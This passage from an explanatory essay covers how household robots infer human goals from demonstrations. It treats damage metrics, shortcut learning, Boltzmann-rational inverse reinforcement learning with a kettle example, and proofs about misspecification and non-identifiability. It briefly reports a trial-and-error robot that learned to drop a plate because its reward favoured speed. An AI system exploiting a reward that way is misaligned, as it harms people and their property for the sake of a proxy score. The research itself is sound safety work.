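$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0),$$

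where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. For a wineglass, Balaji and colleagues chose $\alpha = 1$, $E = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$, so a 16-newton knock destroys it at once. The same knock does nothing to a box of crackers. Heat and liquid work similarly: a laptop loses health once more than 20 simulated drops of liquid are touching it.

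People set these numbers by hand, and the numbers cover only some of what matters in a home. The measure tracks objects and the robot, so someone would lose no points for carrying a boiling kettle past a toddler without spilling, or for cooking with raw sausage on their hands. It also detects only harm that occurred, whereas many safety violations are risks that usually turn out fine. For example, pouring water directly over a laptop loses no points if none lands on it.

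### Training with and without the damage

Balaji and colleagues had people teleoperate a simulated robot in five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf among bottles and glasses, pouring water near a laptop, adding wood to a fire, lifting an egg and wiping a counter. In half of the demonstrations, they saw a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could turn red. In the rest, they saw only the ordinary video. An appendix lists 60 or 90 demonstrations per task, but the paper gives other totals elsewhere.

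They then trained policies on five versions of the data:

- all the demonstrations
- only those that people made with health bars
- only those that people made without them
- all the demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all the demonstrations minus individual moments that led to damage within the next eight steps

Each policy made 30 attempts at each task. An attempt counted as a safe completion if the robot finished and every object's health stayed above 95. The policy trained on all the demonstrations wiped the counter every time, but safely only 35 percent of the time. The policies trained without health bars showed a similar gap across the tasks. Using the health bars during collection, or filtering by damage afterwards, raised safe completion substantially and lowered overall completion only slightly.

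In the counter task, the robot damages its arm if it presses too hard. Operators without a health bar couldn't easily tell how hard they were pressing, so many of their demonstrations may contain misjudgements rather than deliberate risks. Adding health bars doesn't show which it was, because operators who see them learn about the damage and are also reminded that it matters. People might also be more careful with their own wineglasses than with simulated ones.

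Balaji and colleagues also ran two of the policies on a real robot arm, for the shelf and the pouring task. The policy trained on demonstrations without health bars finished the task in 14 of 20 trials, and the one trained on the set with damaging demonstrations removed finished it in 15 of 20. But the policy trained without health bars toppled something fragile, spilled water on the laptop or otherwise behaved unsafely in 15 trials, compared with three for the other. On the project's website, Balaji and colleagues describe the safer robot keeping the water further from the laptop and making room on the shelf by pushing the crackers instead of the bottles.

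This is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations affects safety outside the simulator, although there were only 20 trials. It is weaker evidence about filtering alone, because the filtered set also included demonstrations that people made with health bars. The website also describes the less safe policy as trained on all the data, which further complicates the comparison.

The filter worked because engineers had already decided that wineglasses are fragile and that laptops should stay dry. The robot didn't infer from anyone's behaviour that people care about these things. Engineers also wrote the penalty for damage in the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, in which a robot practised by trial and error. Training with this penalty raised the rate of safe completion from 20 to 100 percent when the robot moved a cup of water.

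### Unsafe acts that nobody demonstrated

Robots also do unsafe things that they didn't copy. In one of these trial-and-error experiments, a robot that had seen no demonstrations had to place a plate on a counter, and it got more reward the closer the plate came to its target. Without a penalty for damage, it learned to drop the plate because that was the fastest way to get it down.

In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 520 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks by GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. They judged 83 attempts unsafe, including 41 in which the robot completed the task. The most common problem was an object slipping out of a weak grip, and the second most common was collisions with obstacles. The human demonstrations they took from the same simulated-kitchen collection contained no unsafe behaviour, so the unsafe attempts were probably poor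 imitations of what people had done.

So a robot may drop a cup even if nobody taught it to. To find out whether it learned this from people, researchers can change the demonstrations and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too, as in the experiments on detours, grip force and damage.

### A person's shortcut and a network's shortcut

In machine learning, *shortcut learning* means that a network relies on a cue that is unrelated to the task but happened to accompany the right action during training. This is different from a parent's shortcut past the play area. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes three robot policies that were told to put a spoon on a towel but went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The scene looked like the training data in which robots picked up cans.

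They separate the features of a scene into those that should determine the action, $u$, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and those that shouldn't, $v$, such as the camera angle. Shortcut learning can arise when the two are correlated in the training data. For two equally large collections that share no values of either $u$ or $v$, and in which the two are independent within each collection, the strength of this correlation is

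$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and $v$ within the two collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one task and one camera angle, then $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1, so the camera angle reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, then $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to a third.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$. They trained it on one task filmed from one angle and a second task filmed from another. When they asked for the second task with the camera at the first angle, the robot often did the first task instead. It succeeded in only 20 percent of these mismatched trials. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, the success rate rose to 75 percent and the robot no longer did the wrong task.

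*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that associate the word "red" with moving down because the red object was at the bottom during training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) found that some vision-language-action models are much more prone to visual shortcuts than others, and that a training method designed to make them rely on the instruction often removes the problem.

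In all these cases, the demonstrators may have done everything correctly. The problem comes from which scenes happened to occur together, and adding the missing combinations can fix it. More variety doesn't help if it creates new correlations. When Xing and colleagues went from two camera angles to ten but gave each task its own angle, success in mismatched trials dropped to zero.

A person's shortcut is harder to remove this way, because the person takes it whatever the camera angle. If most people cut through the play area, filming them in more kitchens won't help.

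## What does standard inference conclude from a biased demonstration?

A robot that infers an objective may handle the boiling kettle no better than one that copies the route. With the most common behavioural model, five recordings of a parent walking through the play area are enough to make the robot almost certain that the parent doesn't care about scalding the toddler. The model doesn't account for habits, so filming more trips makes the robot more confident in that conclusion.

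### How the standard model works

The Boltzmann-rational model gives each available action $a$ a utility $U(a)$, which measures how well the action serves the person's objective. The probability that the person takes the action is

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick better actions. If $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always choose the best action. With $\beta = 1$, an action that is better by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely. In a chore with many steps, $U(a)$ also counts what the person can expect to gain later by continuing to act well.

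Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described each driving route by its features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no route more than the match requires. The probability of a route is then proportional to $e^{\theta^\top f}$, where $f$ lists the route's features and $\theta$ lists their weights.

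The two versions differ when some routes share their first steps. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, and two of them begin on the same road. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. On trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, maximum entropy IRL predicted 78.8 percent of the distance correctly, compared with 77.3 percent for the junction-by-junction model. The kettle scene has only one choice between two routes, so both versions give the same probabilities.

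Matching features guarantees that the robot does as well as the demonstrators by their own objective, even if the inferred weights are wrong. But it also means that if parents habitually carry hot water past a child, the robot will do so about as often.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the Boltzmann model to assign a probability to every candidate objective, because the same behaviour usually fits several. The robot starts with a prior probability $P(R)$ for each objective $R$. After seeing actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in situations $s_1, s_2, \dots$, it applies Bayes' rule:

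$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each choice depends on the current situation and not on earlier choices. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the objective, which someone walking to the table without thinking is not really doing.

### Five trips with the kettle

The parent might have one of two objectives. Under "speed only", only travel time matters. Under "speed and safety", the short route also carries a penalty of 3 for bringing boiling water near the child. These utilities are invented to show the arithmetic, with $\beta = 1$.

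| Objective | $U$(short) | $U$(long) | Probability of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | −2 | −3 | 0.731 |
| Speed and safety | −5 | −3 | 0.119 |

The short route is about six times as likely under "speed only" as under the other objective, so each short trip multiplies the odds of "speed only" by about six. If the robot starts with both objectives equally likely, five short trips leave it favouring "speed only" by about 8,700 to 1. If it instead starts out believing that most parents are careful, with odds of ten to one against "speed only", the same five trips still leave it favouring "speed only" by about 870 to 1.

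Now suppose the parent takes the short route out of habit with probability 0.8 on each trip, and otherwise chooses as before. The probability of the short route becomes $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.731 = 0.946$ under "speed only" and $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.119 = 0.824$ under "speed and safety". The short route is now likely under both objectives, so five short trips favour "speed only" by just 2 to 1.

One trip in an unfamiliar kitchen can then provide more evidence than all five at home. If no habit applies there and the parent takes a long route around a child, the odds change to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of "speed and safety". A robot using the standard model would still favour "speed only" by about 2,600 to 1 after the same trip.

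The result depends on the assumed value of 0.8. If the habit does govern 80 percent of trips and the parent cares about safety, 100 trips at home will typically favour safety by about 13,000 to 1, because the parent will sometimes stop to think and go around. But if the habit governs 95 percent of trips and the robot still assumes 80 percent, 100 trips will typically favour "speed only" by about 3,000 to 1. Adding a habit to the model therefore helps only if its assumed strength is roughly right, and estimating that strength requires separate evidence about habits.

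The trips may not be independent either. If the parent chose the short route once and has repeated it ever since, five trips provide no more evidence than one, and the odds should be 6 to 1.

### Other things the robot can get wrong

Habits are only one source of misspecification. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans argue that IRL can also go wrong when its model is wrong about which actions a person could take, what the person knew, or what long-term plan they were following. If a drying rack outside the frame blocks the long route, a robot that assumes the route was open will infer that the parent dislikes it. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk.

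Another simulation involved a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A program using the standard model estimated how much finishing was worth to her and how random her choices were. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she did the task on day nine, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as very random. A second program allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

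Estimating $\beta$ has the same limited benefit in the kettle scene. A very small $\beta$ raises the probability that a safety-minded parent takes the short route, but only to 0.5. Five short trips in a row would still be evidence that the parent isn't safety-minded.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared the harm from biases with the harm from ignoring them. They found that assuming a Boltzmann-rational person hurt inference far more than any differences between correctly modelled biases did. In one example, a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead settles for a nearby reward without seeing the better one further off. Under the standard model, the person appears to value the nearby reward almost as much as the better one. *GRAIL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from modelling a bias directly. In a small simulated world with two possible goals, its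 method identified the goal every time from partial recordings, while a method based on reinforcement learning did not.

These simulations had a known bias to model. In a home, the robot's designers would first have to find out which biases people have.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically which wrong assumptions are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The robot then picks an objective that would produce those frequencies under its behavioural model. Skalse and Abate ask whether the same behaviour is best under this objective and the true one, and whether the two objectives rank all possible policies in the same order.

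| Behavioural model | When is the best behaviour still right? | When is the whole ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the person always takes a best action | Never, if the model is wrong at all | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | When the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only when $\beta$ is the only error |
| Maximum causal entropy, an extension of maximum entropy IRL to uncertain outcomes | No simple rule | Only when the weight on randomness is the only error |

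Of the three models, the Boltzmann-rational model allows the most patterns of error, as long as the best action remains the most common. A strong habit can violate this condition. In the kettle scene, the short route is worse by 2 for a parent who cares about safety. The next table shows the difference a robot would infer from unlimited recordings at home if it used the standard model and ignored the habit.

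| Share of trips governed by habit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trips by the short route | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Inferred advantage of the short route | −2.00 | −1.34 | −0.11 | +0.61 | +1.54 |

With a weak habit, the robot underestimates the parent's concern but still takes the long route. Once the habit governs more than about 43 percent of trips, the robot takes the short one. More recordings make the robot's estimate more precise but don't correct it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar limit for a method that chooses the settings in which to request demonstrations. The method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods, but if the demonstrator departs from the assumed model, an error proportional to the departure remains.

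A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the ranking, because doubling $\beta$ affects behaviour in the same way as doubling every utility. But the size of the utilities matters if the robot has to weigh the inferred objective against something else, such as an engineer's penalty for broken glass. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that $\beta$ is known, and lists a wrong value as a possible threat to its results because real collections mix people with different noise levels. Standard IRL, however, typically assumes one model for all demonstrations and treats them as equally informative, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out.

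The robot also needs to know how much people discount the future, meaning how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the standard models guarantees the right best behaviour if this rate is wrong, but they presumed that a nearly correct rate would do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then proved that, however close the assumed rate is to the true one, there are objectives for which the inferred objective is almost unrelated to the person's own.

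This can happen because objectives may contain parts that cancel out. For example, an objective might include a reward of 990 for reaching the table and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If each step of delay reduces value by 1 percent, the penalty is worth 990 on arrival, so the pair has no effect on behaviour. A robot that assumes this rate can't tell whether the objective includes the pair. If the true reduction is 2 percent, each visit yields a net reward of 10, which would outweigh everything else in the kettle scene. Being slightly wrong about the effects of actions causes the same kind of problem.

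Skalse and Abate also proved that a complete reversal of preferences can change observed behaviour only slightly. For example, the person takes the short route 50.25 percent of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75 percent of the time if it is worse by 0.01.

These are proofs that no guarantee exists, so they don't show how often inference fails in practice. Nobody has much reason to believe that a parent's objective includes a reward of 990 for reaching the table. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible objectives might remove some of the bad cases, as long as the true objective isn't excluded.

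### People who teach and people who simply act

A person who knows that a robot will learn from a recording may act differently to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether a robot that doesn't know if someone is teaching is safer assuming that they are or that they aren't.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is simply going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a teacher would always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees a person on the pavement. It should lower the chance to one in three if it assumes the person is simply going somewhere, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. The robot learns more from each demonstration when it assumes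 teaching, but it also makes a worse mistake if that assumption is wrong.

Milli and Dragan proved that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff $V$. Let $H_0$ be a person who simply acts and $H_1$ one who teaches, and let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be robots that respond as well as possible to each. Then

$$V(H_1,R_1) \ge V(H_1,R_0) \ge V(H_0,R_0) \ge V(H_0,R_1).$$

The first step holds because $R_1$ is the best response to a teacher. The middle step holds because the paper defines teaching as behaviour that does at least as well with $R_0$ as simply acting does. The last step holds because $R_0$ is the best response to someone who simply acts. So a robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught never does better than one that wrongly assumes it isn't.

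They tested the two robots on existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half of the comparison used people who played only for their own points, and half used people who knew that a learner would see their moves. The robot that assumed people were just playing for points inferred the penalties at least as well as the robot that assumed they were teaching, even when people were trying to teach, though the difference in that case wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that the teaching model fitted only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the simpler model did. In simulations, this mixture lowered the teaching robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the other robot's, but that doesn't explain the whole result.

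For household recordings, this favours the simpler assumption, because someone filming the ninetieth towel of the day is unlikely to choose each fold for what it will teach. But a person who isn't trying to teach is not necessarily Boltzmann-rational, and the result does not rule out inference errors caused by habits.

Milli and Dragan also found that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring their goals. Their example has two goals and three actions. Two of the actions each reveal the goal, and the third is ambiguous. One model makes the recorded actions four times as likely as the other does, but gives the true goals a combined probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148. (The paper's calculation of 0.148 includes an extra factor, which would reverse the comparison.) The less predictive model is wrong about how often people take the revealing actions, but that doesn't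 affect the inference, and it correctly favors the more likely goal after the ambiguous action.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar problem. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something on day 100, a program that wrongly assumes they enjoy boring tasks will still predict their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days.

### A more hopeful bound

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began by proving that a behavioural model can be almost exactly right and still lead to a huge error in the inferred objective. But their proof uses an invented person who departs from the model only in a tiny range around each recorded action, and they consider such a person unlikely to exist.

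They then proved that, under certain conditions, a better model guarantees a smaller limit on the error. If $\theta^*$ contains the true weights in the objective and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the squared error, averaged over the sets of demonstrations the person might give. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's real action probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$. This divergence is averaged over the situations $s$ that the person encounters. The constant $c$ is larger when the evidence against wrong weights grows more sharply as they get further from the right ones.

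Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated people who either underestimated the chance of a wrong step or were too short-sighted. They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had the program infer where the pad was. In all of these tests, when the errors in the behavioural model were small, the errors in the inferred objective were small too.

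For the test on human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them and treated it as the true human policy. They then started with a near-optimal policy as the behavioural model and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the model came closer to the human policy.

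This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem. It involved inferring only one unknown number, and each change moved the model straight towards a known right answer. Researchers trying to improve a model of people in kitchens don't know which changes would do that.

### Why the results disagree

Hong and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Skalse and Abate partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between weights, so an advantage of +0.01 for the short route is very close to −0.01. Skalse and Abate compare how objectives rank policies, so the same two values are as far apart as possible. The first measure seems more sensible for a parent who is nearly indifferent between routes, since a wrong choice would barely matter to them. But small weights can matter a great deal if they concern rare accidents, and the distance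 between weights can understate this.

The two papers also differ in which objectives they count as possible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best, which excludes hidden rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow any objective and require the guarantee to hold for all of them, whereas Hong and colleagues average over demonstrations from a person with one true objective. Their results on discount rates can both be true. Hong and colleagues' bound for a wrong rate shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, a top reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it permits a divergence of up to 500. By comparison, a badly wrong model that ignores the habit in the kettle scene has a divergence of only 1.3.

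The hopeful bound also requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once increasing a weight has made an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in a small grid world, and similar cases may occur in kitchens. For example, a parent might walk towards the play area if they don't care about the child's safety, or if they care so much that they want to lift the child out first.

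The kettle habit also violates the condition. The probability of the short route never falls below 0.8, however much the parent cares about safety, and the logarithm of a probability that levels off like this is not concave. The bound therefore doesn't cover the parent in the example, even though such a habit is realistic.

The conflict with Milli and Dragan is smaller. Hong and colleagues write that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred objective, but they proved only that the upper limit on the error falls. Below that limit, the error can rise when a more predictive model replaces a less predictive one. It is guaranteed to approach zero only as the model becomes almost perfect.

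A household robot that weighs a few named concerns, such as speed, breakage and scalds, is closer to the setting Hong and colleagues study than to one in which any objective is possible. But their result guarantees small errors only when the model is nearly right. For example, a robot with the standard model would infer from the 17 percent handwashing rate in the Raleigh kitchens that not washing is better by about 1.6 units. If most of the people there wanted clean hands, the model is far from right, and recordings alone can't show whether they did.

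## Can goals and biases be separated from behaviour alone?

A robot can't separate people's goals from their biases by observing behaviour alone. Two people can want opposite things and still act identically in every situation if they also differ in how they turn wants into actions. The robot therefore needs a further assumption about people. The assumption can be modest, but the robot can't learn it just by watching.

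### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. One is a reward function $R$. The other is a planner $p$, meaning whatever process turns a reward function into behaviour, biases included. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, then

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The robot sees a person's policy $\pi$ and has to infer their reward function $R$ without knowing $p$, the planner that turns $R$ into $\pi$. But every $R$ fits the policy, because there is always a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

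Suppose the parent with the kettle takes the short route through the play area on every trip. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Value of short route | Value of long route | How the parent chooses | What a robot with this objective would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants only speed | −2 | −3 | Takes the better route | Take the short route |
| Acts from habit, wants speed and safety | −5 | −3 | Takes the usual route | Take the long route |
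| Anti-rational, wants to be slow | +2 | +3 | Takes the worse route | Take the long route, or a longer one |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes the short route regardless | Anything |

All four predict the short route with certainty, so even a thousand trips would not change the robot's beliefs. The earlier calculation with five trips gave an answer only because it assumed how often the parent chooses out of habit.

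Another pair that always fits gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else. A robot that adopted this reward would copy the person exactly, including the detours, as behavioural cloning aims to do.

Whatever the robot does, its loss under some objective is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any objective. The recordings can't rule out that objective, because every objective fits the behaviour.

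### Why more kitchens don't help

Rewards and penalties that cancel out create another ambiguity for IRL. No amount of data from one environment removes it, even when the robot knows the planner, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices have the same problem, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

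Watching the person in different environments often solves this problem, because rewards that cancel in one kitchen may not cancel in another. One exception is people whose impatience varies with the length of the delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally can't identify the right behaviour for them.

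Observing a person in different environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. In every kitchen, an anti-rational person who wants to be slow behaves like a rational person who wants to be fast. Watching someone move through an unfamiliar kitchen can distinguish habit from indifference to safety, but only if the robot assumes that habits weaken there.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people choose the best action given what they know. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute seemingly random choices to information the observer lacks. On this view, a parent who sometimes takes the short route might know that the child is upstairs. That possibility is sensible, but the assumption rules out habits and slips.

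### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Take the shortest program for the person's true planner and reward. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward, which gives the behaviour $\pi$. Then wrap $\pi$ in a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores its reward, and supply a reward of zero. In any reasonable programming language, these additions need only a small number of bits, $c$, so

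$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

The same steps work starting from any pair that fits the behaviour, including the simplest. So the explanation that the person wants nothing is always at most $c$ bits more complex than that pair.

The opposite reward is just as hard to exclude. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $(-p,-R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$, and its description is only two minus signs longer. A program that minimises a score is about as short as one that maximises it.

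Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the behaviour itself. One could instead require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person might pursue a goal in some situations and follow a fixed script in others, which would split the complexity between the planner and the reward. Excluding such pairs would be unwise, because they describe habits rather well.

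### How strong is the argument?

These proofs show that some wrong explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex. One of their reasons is that the true explanation must specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

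The true pair of goals and biases could be very complex and still be the simplest one that fits people's behaviour. The strength of a bias affects what people do, so any program that reproduces their behaviour needs much of the same detail.

The argument might also imply that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, though most people trust it to. A physicist could "explain" every event in the universe with a law that lists them all, and this law would be only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates those events. But physics may really consist of laws acting on initial conditions, whereas nobody knows whether a brain contains a reward function separate from its planner. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect the shortest program for a person's behaviour to divide into those two parts.

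Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite. Few would object to assuming that people usually do better than the worst they could, and that assumption would exclude the opposite reward. It is much harder to choose between a parent who doesn't mind the risk and one who does mind but acts from habit. Both are ordinary people, and no such general assumption distinguishes them.

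The argument also concerns only what people do, not how they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want him to win so that he feels flattered and expect to lose because he seems confident. Calling makes sense in either case. A head camera doesn't record reasoning, but someone who could inspect Alice's might be able to tell which explanation was right, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

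### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Because this is impossible without assumptions, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the environments or that the person is close to optimal.

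Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased:

- a myopic one that saw only nearby rewards
- a naive one that overvalued immediate rewards and didn't foresee giving in to them
- a sophisticated one that had the same weakness but planned around it
- an overconfident one that underestimated the chance of a wrong step
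- an underconfident one that overestimated it

Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

The planner was a neural network that repeatedly updated its estimate of how good each square was. It was differentiable, meaning a program could calculate how a small change to the planner or the reward would alter the predicted behaviour. The program could then adjust either one to fit the demonstrations.

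Algorithm 1 trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It then kept the planner fixed and inferred the rewards that best explained another 1,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 2 used 8,000 demonstrations without known rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and used that planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

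Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward a robot would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred objective. For comparison, they trained the same network to assume an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator.

| Average score (percent) | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
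|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But when the demonstrators weren't noisy, the exact planner did best, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. Replacing the exact planner with a network lowered the score by about nine points, and learning the bias recovered none of that loss. For the optimal demonstrator alone, the exact planner scored 98 percent and the learned planners about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

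That conclusion seems too pessimistic when demonstrators are noisy, as real people are. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did very badly and Algorithm 1 did very well. The most useful comparison would be with an exact planner that allows for noise, but Shah and colleagues don't report one.

The network planned poorly partly because it had to learn from examples how to plan. It also ran only ten rounds of updates, each of which mainly passes information between neighbouring squares, so it may have missed rewards on the far side of the grid. Better networks could reduce these errors.

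Another of their tests illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When Algorithm 2 skipped the training on an optimal agent, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids better than any other method, with 72 percent accuracy. But the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless, scoring 2.6 percent. Presumably the network represented the goals in a form that worked only with its own planner. The exact planner's inferred rewards scored 98 percent, even though it predicted only 26 percent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

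All of this took place in simulation, where each demonstrator had the same bias in every grid. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a person may be careful with knives but not with kettles.

### When a bias reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a robot that correctly models a person's bias can learn more about what that person wants than it could if the person were perfectly rational.

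In one example, a simulated driver has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whether or not they care about speed, so a robot watching them learns almost nothing about how much they value it. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. A robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore learn something about how much they value speed.

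Chan, Critch and Dragan measure this by mutual information,

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi),$$

where $H(\theta)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the person's preferences $\theta$, and $H(\theta \mid \pi)$ is what remains once it knows their behaviour. The driver had four possible sets of preferences, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about one bit, and watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed less than a hundredth of a bit.

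Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If a parent always takes the route they prefer, a robot can learn which route that is, but not how strongly they prefer it. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, a parent who takes the short route on 12 percent of trips considers it two units worse than the other route, and one who takes it on 27 percent considers it one unit worse. Chan, Critch and Dragan proved that in some environments, Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals a person's preferences completely, while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about them.

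In small random environments, every bias tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses improved inference at some strength, given enough data. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

The robot also has to know about the bias. When it wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. When it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, it often did better than with the Boltzmann model. That is encouraging, because psychologists are more likely to know that people are impatient than how impatient a particular cook is.

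### Limits instead of a behavioural model

A robot might not need a full model of people's biases if it knows roughly how large their errors are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator $k$ a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far they fall short of the best possible behaviour. The robot then keeps every reward function $r$ that respects all the limits:

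$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d \;-\; r^\top d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

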